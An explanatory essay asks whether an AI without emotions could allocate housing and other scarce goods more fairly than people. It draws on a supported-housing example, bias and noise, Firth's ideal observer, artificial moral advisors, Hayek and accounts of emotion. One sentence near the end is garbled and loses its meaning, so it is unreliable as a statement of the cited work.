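# Could an AI without emotions allocate resources more fairly than people, and what values would it need?

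## The question and the distinctions it needs

Societies allocate some scarce goods by decision instead of selling them, including donor organs, subsidised flats, disaster aid and places at selective public schools. The allocator, which makes the decision, may be a caseworker, a committee, a points formula or an AI system. Human allocators get tired, like some applicants more than others, owe favours and hold prejudices. Some people therefore hope that an AI system, which they believe has no feelings or allegiances, would allocate goods more fairly. That hope combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

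A city has one free place in supported housing, an affordable flat with a case manager, and two households want it. Household A is a man in his fifties with a chronic illness who has slept outdoors for years. Household B is a mother with a young child who lost her flat two months ago. Whoever misses out goes to an emergency shelter. Suppose the best available forecast gives A a 70 per cent chance of becoming homeless again within two years if he goes to the shelter, and 60 per cent if he gets the flat. For B the figures are 40 and 15 per cent. A is more vulnerable, but B would gain more, because the flat would reduce B's risk by 25 percentage points and A's by only 10.

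The figures are illustrative, but caseworkers in St. Louis, Missouri, faced this kind of choice for years. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler) studies the city's homelessness records from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers had no formula for setting priorities and had to balance a household's vulnerability against the good a placement was likely to do. Such choices are hard to avoid when housing is scarce, and *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) considers it realistic to assume that the city it models can house only 5 per cent of its shelter population. People also disagree about which households should come first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants chose between households in ten pairs drawn from St. Louis records. Their choices fell into two styles, one favouring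 the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness and the other favouring the household at lower risk.

### Predicting, valuing and applying

Any allocation involves three tasks. The allocator has to predict what will happen to each household with and without the flat. It has to value those outcomes, which here means deciding whether A's greater need counts for more than B's greater gain. And it has to apply the decision consistently, so that households with the same files get the same answer even if different offices decide their cases in different months.

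In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) argue for separating prediction from valuation, which are easy to confuse. In their formulation, a distribution rule gives amount R of the resource to client X if and only if X has attribute Y. Often nobody can observe Y when the decision is made. An employment office that wants to train people who would otherwise stay jobless cannot see who will be jobless in six months, so it has to predict this from work histories and similar data. A bad prediction will send the training to the wrong person, but even a perfect prediction doesn't explain why future unemployment, rather than past contribution or present hardship, should determine who gets a place.

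*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) shows how much depends on that open question. Das takes three rules from the political theorist Jon Elster's work on how institutions ration goods. Let *w* be a household's welfare, reduced to a single scale. An institution can give the good to the household with the lowest *w* beforehand, the one that will have the highest *w* afterwards, or the one whose *w* will rise most. Suppose *w* is the chance of keeping a home for two years, and add Household C, a working couple between leases.

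| Household | *w* without the flat | *w* with the flat | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| B | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| C | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

With the same forecasts, A comes first if the rule is greatest need, C if it is best end state, and B if it is greatest gain. Institutions use all three rules. Most US homelessness services go mainly by need, some elite schools take the pupils who will finish strongest whether or not the school adds much, and battlefield medics treat the people they can help most. Das does not think any of the rules is right everywhere. Organ waiting lists commonly put sicker patients first because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them, even though transplanting healthier patients sooner might give better results overall.

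Even if an AI system predicted perfectly and applied its rule consistently, someone would still have to choose the rule. In practice, the tasks also affect each other. Some of the 458 participants saw a computed risk forecast next to the household's details. Seeing it nudged undecided people towards the lower-risk household, so a forecast meant to inform a choice of values seems to have shifted that choice.

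### Emotion, politics, bias and noise

Supporters hope that an AI system would remove emotion, politics and bias from allocation. These are different things. Emotion would be pity for B's child, or irritation with A for shouting at the intake desk.

Politics can mean party loyalty and favours, such as giving a flat to a councillor's supporter, which almost nobody defends. It can also mean the public argument that settles who should come first. The scoring systems in US homelessness services have well-known faults, but Pokharel and colleagues point out that they at least came out of public argument. An allocator can drop the favours, but if it drops the argument as well, someone still has to choose the ranking and no longer has to persuade anybody.

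Bias is systematic departure from a standard, which may be statistical, legal or moral. It can occur without emotion. A calm caseworker with no political allegiance can underrate A's illness every time because the form has no box for it. Whether a habit counts as bias depends on the standard. Habitually choosing B is biased if the standard is need, but not if it is greatest gain.

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, with no consistent direction. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman, a psychologist, told Nesterak that bias is the average of the errors, noise is their variability, and together they make up the total error.

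mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose A's true vulnerability score is 12, and five caseworkers score him 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Their average is right, so the bias is zero, and the mean squared error of 8 is all noise. If a formula scores him 9 every time, the noise is zero, the bias is −3 and the mean squared error is 9. The formula is perfectly consistent but slightly less accurate than the caseworkers.

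Noise is in one respect easier to measure than bias, because an organisation doesn't need to know the right answer. It can give the same case to many of its staff separately and compare their judgements, which Kahneman calls a noise audit. In an audit of insurance underwriters, executives had expected judgements to vary by about 10 per cent, but the actual figure was about 55. Noise can't be detected in a single decision, so B could not tell from her own file whether it was why she did not get the flat. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony says that algorithms remove this variation, since they return the same judgement until someone changes them, but he grants that they may introduce systematic bias from the human judgements behind them. Software that replaces noise with bias could leave A and B better or worse off, depending on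 how much of each there was.

### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Suppose the city tosses a coin for the flat. The procedure is fair in an obvious sense, because A and B have equal chances and no official can play favourites. But if need ought to decide who gets the flat, the outcome is unfair when B wins, because A needs it more. An unfair procedure can also produce the result that the need rule requires, as when a caseworker gives A the flat because he is her cousin. Computer scientists have adopted this distinction. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) uses "distributive" for the fairness of results and "procedural" for the fairness of the process.

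In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, David Miller argues that the justice of a procedure does not reduce to the justice of its results. Sometimes there is no right result to aim at. For example, a coin toss is a just way to decide which team kicks off because neither team has a claim to do so. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases where an outcome is just because a just process produced it. Housing seems different to anyone who thinks that A's illness or B's child gives them a claim to it. But if the claims are equally strong, or people cannot agree how to weigh them, a lottery again seems defensible.

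Checking outcomes alone can also miss an unfair process. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that two models with identical spreads of predictions may use entirely different criteria for different groups. A model might house equal shares of men and women while assessing the men on income and the women on age. Researchers have repeatedly found, in legal, medical and economic settings, that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair.

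Supporters of AI allocation mostly have one procedural virtue in mind, consistency. Miller writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that justice requires treating relevantly like cases alike, but that to be just, institutions should also gather reliable information about each claimant and allow appeals. A system that gives the same answer every time but allows no appeals meets only some of these requirements.

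### Three kinds of AI allocator

"An AI" could mean at least three sorts of machine here, and their values come from different places.

The oldest sort is a written formula. More than a thousand North American communities have used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that asks homeless people where they sleep, how their health is and whether they have been in jail. A fixed rubric turns the answers into a score. In Los Angeles, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), people who scored between 8 and 17 once joined a queue for supported housing, ordered by score. The local housing authority later used the score only to decide who was eligible. An optimiser is more elaborate. People write down a goal and some limits, and a computer searches for the allocation that best meets the goal within those limits. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce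 Societal Resources* (2023) applies this method to Los Angeles housing, with a budget and fairness constraints, and suggests that housing the most vulnerable first may not give the best overall outcomes. In both cases the values come from whoever wrote the points, the goal or the limits. These values are written down, so critics can read them if the owners publish them.

A statistical model learns patterns from past cases, and its values depend on what its builders train it to predict. A model trained to predict past decisions reflects the values of the people who made them. Using the St. Louis records, Pokharel and colleagues trained models to predict where caseworkers had sent each household. They measured success by the chance that a model ranks a household that got a given placement above one that did not, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their best models reached about 0.95.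 Even a short rule reached 0.87 for transitional housing, the more intensive option. It picked out households with a male head who had an income of $666.50 a month or less and either had called the hotline before or was under 23, and households with a female head under 19. The researchers wanted to understand the caseworkers and had no plan to replace them. But a model built to copy those decisions would also copy the different treatment of men and women, whether or not there was a good reason for it. There may have been one, such as which buildings took whom.

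If the builders specify an outcome instead, the values come from their choice of outcome. A seemingly neutral target such as "did not return to homeless services within two years" counts a man who died in the first winter as a success unless someone corrects for it.

A large language model is a system trained on vast amounts of mostly human text to predict and produce text, then trained further to act as an assistant. Even if nobody writes a housing policy into it, it can have leanings that come from the text, the developer's further training and the user's instructions, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Pokharel and colleagues gave the ten household pairs to eight language models without telling them which rule to follow. When the models saw only the risk forecasts, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the more intensive housing to the higher-risk household 94 per cent of the time, while the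 other seven tended to favour the lower-risk household. Models can also be inconsistent. Two small models each ranked several hundred real households twice, and the rank correlation between a model's first and second attempts ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. All these models are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a broader allocation problem, in which four commercial models divided a hypothetical social budget for Spain and Germany among twelve areas of spending.

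### Weber's official

The wish for an unfeeling allocator is older than computers. The German sociologist Max Weber described a human version in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. In the chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, he argues that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it eliminates "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements" from its business. The official acts *sine ira et studio* (without anger or partiality), a phrase from the Roman historian Tacitus, and replaces the lord who gave out of sympathy, favour or gratitude. Weber compares a developed bureaucracy to a machine set beside hand production, and he mentions how angrily people rejected the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in papers and fees at the top and drops a verdict at the bottom.

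Weber did not think this served everyone. He wrote that people without property get little from formal equality before the law because they want officials to even out life chances, which calculable rules do not do.

Weber also did not ask the official to choose the ends. Sager and Rosser (2021) stress in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that his model is an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided construct for comparison with real cases, and neither a description of real offices nor a recommendation. In the model, passion belongs to the politician, who fights over aims, and the official carries out the result. In the housing case, this would mean applying a decision without feeling and leaving the valuing to politics. Anyone who asks a language model to choose between A and B without giving it a rule goes further than Weber, by handing over the valuing as well. The separation was incomplete even in Weber's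 Germany, where officials used their better information to push their own aims.

Supporters of AI allocation argue that software with no moods, loyalties or grudges would distribute resources more fairly than people do. *Governing by Algorithm* (Sunstein 2022) makes a cautious version of this argument about government agencies. A philosophical version appeals to the ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial and whose reactions determine what is right. Defenders of emotion reply that pity, indignation and guilt carry information about what is fair, so an allocator without them would miss some of it. Others hold that "without bias" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a standard. Still others hold that people must choose the values whatever the machine can do, and that the real dispute is over which people should choose them.

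## The case for an allocator without emotion

Supporters of an emotionless allocator usually begin with how people decide under pressure. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. A hospital ethics committee has more time, but its members often skip some of the papers and listen to some colleagues more than others.

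Most people agree that ignorance, confusion, excessive emotion and favouritism spoil a moral judgement, if only because they accuse their opponents of all four. The surgeon would probably agree too, so nobody has to bring in a theory of justice that he rejects in order to call his choice flawed. The full argument combines claims from several writers, few of whom would accept all of it:

1. Human allocators often fall short of their own standards, because they lack information, get tired, favour people they like and overreact to vivid cases.
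2. Emotion causes many of these failures.
3. A machine without emotion can do whatever useful work emotion does in moral judgement, and do it at least as well.
4. Such a machine can gather the relevant facts, treat like cases alike, and resist bribes and threats.
5. People can give the machine its principles, so it doesn't need feelings in order to have aims.

Conclusion: judged by people's own principles, a machine without emotion would allocate more fairly than people do.

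### Firth's ideal observer

The philosophical model for such a judge comes from Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), which analyses what moral statements mean. On his account, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He gave the observer six characteristics.

Firth's ideal observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. In the housing example, it knows exactly what will happen to the sick man, A, and to the mother, B, with and without the flat. Firth did not restrict this knowledge to morally relevant facts, because he would then have needed a moral theory to identify them. The observer is also omnipercipient, meaning it can imagine all these facts vividly and at the same time. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) quotes Firth's reason for adding this, which is that people fail to treat strangers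 like brothers largely because they can't imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly as a brother's.

The observer is disinterested, which means it has no interest in any particular person or thing as such. Firth's test is whether someone could state the interest without a proper name or a word like "I" or "this". Wanting the flat to go to the sickest applicant passes this test, but wanting it to go to A because he is my cousin does not. The observer is also consistent in its reactions and dispassionate, a condition that later writers have interpreted differently. In all other respects it is normal, like an average human being.

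*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) takes Firth's term "dispassionate" to mean unaffected by emotions, including love and compassion. By contrast, the philosopher R. M. Hare, citing only Firth, described the ideal observer in 1972 as equally benevolent to everyone. Neither summary matches Firth's text. He models dispassionateness on disinterestedness, and rules out emotions such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred, which people direct at particular individuals as such. His observer would be allowed to pity anybody who has slept outdoors for years, but not to pity one person because he is that person.

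Another passage, which Campbell quotes, supports the narrow reading. Firth considers giving his observer love and compassion, and says this would involve no logical mistake. He decides against it because he thinks these virtues help a judge only by providing knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. He would be unlikely to argue this way if he had already excluded all emotion. The theory also needs an observer that reacts, and the philosopher Richard Brandt took the reaction to be a feeling of approval.

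Firth therefore gives less support to an emotionless machine than his vocabulary suggests. His observer fully imagines everybody's suffering and responds as a normal person would, but without favouritism. Software with no feelings is free of personal hatred, but that alone doesn't give it the vivid grasp of other lives that Firth also required. Some of his critics wanted the observer to have more feeling. Jonathan Harrison preferred Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whose sympathy stirs its passions, and Rankin (2010) argues in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* that only a passionate being can supply the motivation to act.

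A more common complaint is that no person or computer is omniscient, so nobody can learn how the ideal observer would react. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) replies that the observer is a standard of rightness, not a procedure for making decisions. People need only predict its reactions reliably, as a zoologist can predict a bat's behaviour without being able to echolocate.

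An AI system might make such predictions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe one method in which perhaps a thousand people write moral problems and judge one another's, and a model learns to predict their verdicts. The model would then predict what the surgeon would say when rested and unhurried. They think a serious drawback of this method is that the model can't give reasons that a rejected patient would recognise as reasons, and they prefer to start from features of patients that people regard as morally relevant. Either way, the machine learns from human judgements, so although it would have no emotions of its own, its answers would still depend on whatever sympathy went into those judgements.

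### The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu want to build something close to Firth's observer, for a user who has principles but keeps failing to live up to them. Most of their examples are small, such as someone who cares about the environment but throws a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the bin's contents go. In a larger example, Zaire and India responded to bubonic plague in the 1990s with military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria prompted nothing similar, although they made more people ill and killed more. People react more strongly to a rare disaster than to frequent small losses, even when they say that every life counts equally.

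The advisor would gather information from its surroundings, organise it according to the user's criteria, compare the options and recommend the one that fits those criteria best. A strict utilitarian's advisor would consider only expected utility, while a religious user's would give that some weight alongside other considerations. Many people have no explicit moral theory, so the software could ask them about a range of cases and work out rules from their answers. It could also rank all the options, so the user could see how far each falls short.

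The allocator's designers accept that human morality depends heavily on emotion, and they identify four functions of emotion. It substitutes for calculations that people have no time to make. It draws attention to morally important features of a situation before anyone has reflected on them. On a view that goes back to David Hume, to approve or disapprove of something is to feel an emotion towards it. Emotion also moves people to act on their judgements.

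They think software can take over the first two functions and do them better. Their main example is disgust, which may quickly alert people to antisocial behaviour such as heavy drinking in public, but also leads some people to condemn homosexuality, where it may not be responding to anything morally relevant. An advisor could flag only the features that matter by the user's own standards. They concede that software cannot replace emotion in approval, since the user still has to endorse the advice. They suggest only aids for motivation, such as sensors that warn people when low blood sugar is likely to make them aggressive. The advisor could even show its user when compassion or anger is the right response.

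This argument is careful, but the software can flag what matters "by the user's own standards" only if the user has managed to state them. Emotional reactions may be valuable partly because they draw attention to things nobody had thought to list.

The principles come from the user because people disagree about what counts as moral, and an advisor that imposed one answer would override their autonomy. Its advice therefore has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu don't think ethical relativism is defensible, but they regard a relativist advisor as a practical first step, because surprising advice may make people revise their principles. To keep the advisor from being useful to a psychopath, a panel of moral experts would add basic filters, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal.

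Respect for the user's autonomy is a good defence of a personal advisor but a much weaker defence of an allocator. The person with the cup chooses the principles, receives the advice and can ignore it. In the housing office, the user would be the caseworker or the city. A and B live with the result but may hold quite different principles, and applying the city's values to B more efficiently does not respect her autonomy.

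### Empathy, consistency and bribes

The best-known case against one particular emotion is *Against Empathy* (2016), by the psychologist Paul Bloom. He defines empathy as feeling what you believe another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else, and people tend to direct it at those who are near, attractive or similar to themselves. It is also insensitive to numbers, because nobody can feel the pain of a thousand strangers a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. One of his examples is a vaccine that makes a little girl seriously ill. Anyone who sees her suffer will want to stop the programme. If stopping it would kill a dozen other children, people would feel no empathy for them, because nobody can yet say who they are.

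Such cases are common in allocation. B's child is sitting in the intake office, while the family that will need the next flat hasn't lost its home yet. In experiments on giving, people often help one described person more than a larger group, which broadly fits what Bloom says.

Bloom does not recommend an allocator that feels nothing, however. In his book, subtitled *The Case for Rational Compassion*, he separates compassion, which is warmth and concern for other people, from sharing their feelings. He thinks people need some such concern to want to do good at all, and should then use reasoning to decide how. His argument is against letting a caseworker's distress at B's story settle who gets the flat, so anyone defending an emotionless allocator needs a further argument for giving up concern for both households.

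Consistency is easier to defend. Giubilini and Savulescu take Firth's consistency condition to mean that the same criteria and the same facts produce the same advice. This would remove random variation between decisions, but the criteria could still be unfair, as they would be if a city refused a flat to everyone over fifty.

A formula cannot be bribed, and it has no relatives to favour and no career for a councillor to threaten. Albania's government appealed to this idea in 2025 when it gave an AI system the title of minister and promised public tenders free of corruption. But the people who enter the data, set the weights and award the software contract are still open to all these pressures. Automation moves the opportunity for corruption from thousands of small decisions to a few large ones. Auditors can monitor a few decisions more easily, provided that the code and the records are open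 to them. If they are closed, one bribe can affect many more allocations than before.

### Allocating everything by computer

Jacque Fresco, a self-taught American designer who died in 2017, wanted computers to allocate nearly everything. He promoted a "resource-based economy" through his organisation, the Venus Project, and in *The Best That Money Can't Buy* (2002). Under this system, the world's resources would be the common heritage of all people, and goods would be available without money, barter or debt. Sensors would monitor soil, water, stocks and demand, and computers would use the data to match production to what people need and the planet can supply. Fresco said that such a society would make decisions by the scientific method instead of leaving them to politicians. He told people who feared rule by machines that the real danger was selfish people misusing machines.

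Fresco also expected automation to make most goods abundant, which would leave much less to ration. Donor kidneys and houses by the sea would still be scarce. Measuring soil or stocks also can't determine whether one person's need should outweigh another's gain.

The classic objection to central planning is about facts, though, and it would apply even if everyone shared the same values. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place, because much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which supplier is reliable, or what a family would give up to live near a grandmother. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of users economise on it without knowing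 why it is scarce, whereas a planner would need to learn what each of them can most easily do without.

Some economists have treated resource allocation as a problem of computing power. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, wrote in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that an electronic computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second, and that the market was a pre-electronic calculating device. *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), by Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, describes methods for the calculation. Most products use only a few others directly, so a computer can reach good approximations for a whole economy without solving every equation exactly. Computers are now much faster, sensors and digital records capture much that only a foreman used to know, and large retailers plan their own supply chains in great detail.

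These replies largely deal with the arithmetic, but Hayek's point was mainly about the inputs. Retailers plan inside a market and can use its prices to judge what things are worth elsewhere. Even Cockshott and Cottrell kept a kind of market for consumer goods, in which people spend labour credits, so that planners could see what people wanted. Some knowledge also arises only when people face a real choice. And people who know a computer will allocate by reported need have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

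The objection is weaker for the narrower tasks this debate is mostly about. In a kidney exchange, for example, a wife needs a kidney and her husband's doesn't match, a brother and sister elsewhere have the same problem, and the two pairs swap donors. With many pairs, the possible swaps become too complicated to work out by hand, and, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note, transplant centres already use algorithms. Kidney exchange works without prices because medical tests supply most of the information needed to find a match. Housing falls between kidney exchange and Fresco's whole economy, because a database can hold A's diagnosis and B's income but may well not hold the fact that B's violent former partner lives across the street from the flat.

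### Objections from moral psychology

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object to Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal on different grounds. The advisor needs a stable set of values to work from, and they argue that people do not have one. People's priorities shift with the way a question is framed and with experience, as many people's did after they watched the video of George Floyd's murder. A user is never free enough of bias to enter her "true" values. They add that this flexibility is often useful, because new situations require new priorities.

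Values also conflict more often than the proposal acknowledges. A filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. Liu and colleagues doubted that software could handle many such conflicts, because it would need explicit numerical thresholds. This objection is weaker now that language models accept principles and exceptions in ordinary words. It is harder to tell whether a model will resolve a conflict as its user would wish.

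People tend to accept advice that suits their existing views and reject the rest, so the advisor could end up only reinforcing those views. If it learned from which recommendations its user accepted, it would gradually tell her more of what she wanted to hear. It also gives her no motive to follow advice she dislikes. A user who always followed it might lose the skill of judging for herself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also worry about this loss of skill, and recommend advisors that ask questions over ones that issue verdicts.

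An institution escapes some of these problems. A city can write down its rule, publish it and apply it to everyone for a year, even if officials' feelings change. But the people who write the rule are as open to framing as the St. Louis participants who were swayed by a risk forecast. Selective acceptance also remains a problem if caseworkers can override the system. Barring overrides largely solves it, but also removes the person who might have noticed the former partner across the street.

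Liu and colleagues see more promise in a specialised advisor for hospitals, where clinicians share a set of principles and keep extensive records. They are cautious even there, and point to IBM's Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as a promising example. Its cancer recommendations aimed only to maximise disease-free survival, so it could not consider anything else the patient valued.

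The first of the five premises is well supported, since people do fall short of their own standards, and Liu and colleagues rely on that fact as much as their opponents do. The claim that emotion is to blame is only partly right. It fits favouritism and the influence of a vivid case, but not the surgeon's missing charts and lack of sleep, which are problems that rested people with full information would avoid as well as a machine would. The machine is more consistent than people, but whether it is also better informed and more honest depends on what the records contain and who controls the system. People can supply the principles, though they will make some of the usual human errors in doing so, and the argument leaves out which people should do it.

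The weakest premise is that a machine can do everything useful that emotion does. Giubilini and Savulescu concede part of it when they leave approval to the user, and Bloom wants to keep compassion. Without this premise, the argument still supports using an unfeeling machine to apply a rule that people have already agreed on, when the relevant facts are on record. It gives much less support to letting the machine decide what matters.

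## The case that emotion carries information about fairness

Defenders of emotion think that an allocator without it would be missing something, but they disagree about what. Some hold that pity and indignation lead people to notice things that no form records. Others hold that people who feel no concern do nothing about injustices they know of. The most radical claim, from David Hume, is that without feeling, no outcome would matter more than any other, so an allocator would have no goal. Some of these claims count against an AI system more than others do.

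### Emotions as judgements

In *California v. Brown* (1987), a US Supreme Court case about what judges may tell juries before sentencing, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a sentence should be a reasoned moral response, not "mere sympathy or emotion". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses the case in *Compassion*, a chapter of her book *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), and points out that people who call emotion irrational may mean either that it involves no thought or that the thought in it is bad.

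Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, answers the first charge with an example from her own life. Flying home to her dying mother, she felt angry with the flight attendants for smiling as if everything were normal. The anger faded when she reflected that they had meant no offence. A mere surge of bodily energy would not have faded for a reason like that. She concludes that an emotion is about something and depends on beliefs about it. In her view, a person who feels an emotion sees its object in a particular light and regards it as valuable and as important to their own life, which is why she grieved for her own mother in particular.

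On this account, compassion contains three judgements. A caseworker who feels it for A, the man who has slept outdoors for years, judges that his suffering is serious, that he did not bring it on himself, and that his good is part of what she cares about. Each of these judgements can be true or false, so compassion can be informative.

Some philosophers reject the thought in compassion. The Stoics held that only a person's own bad choices can really damage their life, so pitying people for being ill or poor is a mistake and an insult to their dignity. Nussbaum doubts that many modern critics of emotion would accept this. A housing office can't accept it, because if losing a home does little harm, there is little reason to allocate flats carefully. Critics who think homelessness matters need a different objection, usually that people feel compassion too unevenly.

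### What a caseworker's unease might reveal

Suppose the caseworker reads out the address of the flat to B, the mother. B goes quiet, then says it's fine. Nothing in the file has changed, but the caseworker feels uneasy, so she asks again in private and learns about the violent former partner across the street. Without her unease, she would have moved on to the next question.

The philosopher Sabine Roeser makes a similar case about risk in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018). Experts often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. People who are angry about a risk may know less than the experts about both numbers, but Roeser argues that they may be responding to something the calculation omits, such as who bears the risk, who profits and whether anyone asked for consent. Two families might have the same 40 per cent chance of returning to homelessness,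 one after a run of bad luck and the other because the city demolished its building. The second family's indignation responds to a difference that the forecast doesn't show. Whether that difference should affect who gets a flat is a further question, but officials can't consider it until somebody raises it.

In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), the feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar gives special weight to feelings that go against accepted norms, which she calls "outlaw" emotions. Some people on welfare, for example, feel resentment when society expects them to be grateful. Someone who feels this way alone may doubt her own sanity, but people who discover that others share the feeling can begin to work out what is wrong. A may resent having to tell a stranger whether he has been in jail to earn points for a flat. If many applicants feel the same way, they may realise that the questionnaire favours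 people who trust officials enough to answer it fully.

Philosophers disagree about how far such a feeling can justify a belief. Silva (2021), in *The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions*, imagines a woman called Raquel, who lives in a society with no concept of sexual harassment. A stranger squeezes her on a night out. Her friends are excited or jealous, and she believes she should be flattered, but she also feels uneasy and angry. On one view, her anger makes her look for reasons, and only the reasons she finds can justify her in thinking the man did wrong. On a stronger view, the anger itself gives her some justification, much as seeing a red ball gives her some reason to believe it is red. Silva thinks neither view yet explains how Raquel can be justified when nearly everything else she believes suggests he did nothing wrong.

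The weaker view is enough for a housing office. The caseworker's unease about B is a good reason to ask another question before anyone signs the lease, even if it isn't a reason to change the decision.

### When unease misleads

The same caseworker's feelings could also badly mislead her. Adam Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that poverty alone arouses little compassion and that people tend to despise a beggar, while they readily pity someone who has fallen from riches into poverty. B had a flat two months ago, and A has been on the street for years. If something like Smith's pattern holds here, the caseworker will probably feel more for B, even if the city's standard is need, which puts A first.

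Jaggar adds that people absorb their society's prejudices as they learn what to feel, and may still feel contempt for a group after changing their minds about it. The caseworker may therefore feel uneasy about placing A in a building with families, and this may feel exactly like her unease about B's address. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the feeling leads to a fact that someone else can check. A colleague could check the former partner's address, but not the impression that "he doesn't seem ready for a flat". This test would not have helped Raquel, because her friends could agree with her about what happened and still disagree about what it meant.

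Even well-directed compassion can mislead when a rule is in force. Hume notes in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that judges sometimes take from a poor man to give to a rich one. A single ruling can offend our compassion even though the whole system of law benefits everyone. If the city's rule gives the flat to A, the caseworker will feel awful about sending a mother and child to a shelter, but that may show only that there was one flat. If caseworkers bent the rule whenever they felt this way, flats would go to whichever applicants moved them most. But if caseworkers across the city feel uneasy about the same kind of case, the city should look at the rule again.

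### Having an emotion and representing one

Supporters of AI allocation can accept nearly all of this and reply that a machine could use emotions as data without having any. Caseworkers could record their unease, and a language model could read every interview transcript and flag the point where B went quiet. It could do this as reliably for the fiftieth interview of the day as for the first. A system could represent B's fear without feeling it, just as a doctor can know that a patient is frightened without being frightened.

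What an AI without emotions would lack depends on what emotions are. If they are judgements, as Nussbaum thinks, it could in principle make many of the same ones. *Emotions are not mere judgments* objects that she leaves out feeling. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* similarly argues that being angry feels like something, whereas it is hard to say what judging that someone has wronged you feels like. But this objection does little for the case against machines, because it is unclear which fact about B anyone would miss by making all the right judgements and feeling nothing.

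Nussbaum's account suggests a different gap. If an emotion treats its object as important to the life of whoever feels the emotion, a system can represent that A's illness is bad for A, and that the caseworker cares about him, without A mattering to the system. A could matter to the system in Nussbaum's sense only if things could go well or badly for the system itself.

Nussbaum's criticism of Kant is more useful in practice. As she reads him, Kant treats compassion like a bell that rings when someone is suffering and prompts people to help. She replies that a bell doesn't show what is wrong or help anyone recognise the same problem elsewhere. A tick box marked "caseworker uneasy" would have the same defect. A useful record would include what the unease was about, for example that B stopped talking when she heard the address. Once somebody has written that down, a machine can use it without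 feeling anything.

The reply therefore works well for reactions that people have already had and described. A model trained on thousands of interviews may well learn that silence after an address matters, because people have often reacted to such silences. But there may be no reactions to learn from when a new kind of problem appears, and a city that replaced its caseworkers with the model would produce fewer such reactions.

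### Concern as a motive

People can see that something is unjust and still do nothing. Hume wrote in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that it is one thing to know virtue and another "to conform the will to it". *Pity and Compassion as Social Virtues* similarly divides compassion into appreciating that someone is suffering, feeling distress about it, and being moved to help if possible.

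Several writers argue that action depends on feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposes in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that bodily feelings help people choose by marking some options as good and others as bad, and that brain-damaged patients who lack these feelings can reason about a choice and still make it badly. In *Civil Passions* (2008), the political theorist Sharon Krause criticises theories of justice that ask citizens to set their feelings aside when they deliberate, because citizens who did so would have little motivation to act on their conclusions. She thinks even impartial judgement involves feeling, since people deliberate about what they care about.

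A machine doesn't seem to need any of this. People need concern partly because they have other things they would like to be doing. An optimiser with the goal of housing the neediest household will select A, and it has no other desires to distract it. This argument is convincing when the task is to apply a rule.

The case for applying rules without emotion is less convincing when the rule is bad. Nussbaum draws on the philosopher Jonathan Glover's work on Nazism, which describes people whose compassion for a victim, often one standing in front of them, overcame their ideology. Other Nazis said they were following a Kantian morality of duty. A system that only pursues its objective would apply a cruel rule as reliably as a fair one. Officials' feelings are unreliable too, since people with ordinary emotions, including loyalty and fear, have carried out terrible orders. But a caseworker's conscience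 is some protection, and a machine has nothing similar unless its designers give it grounds for stopping or objecting.

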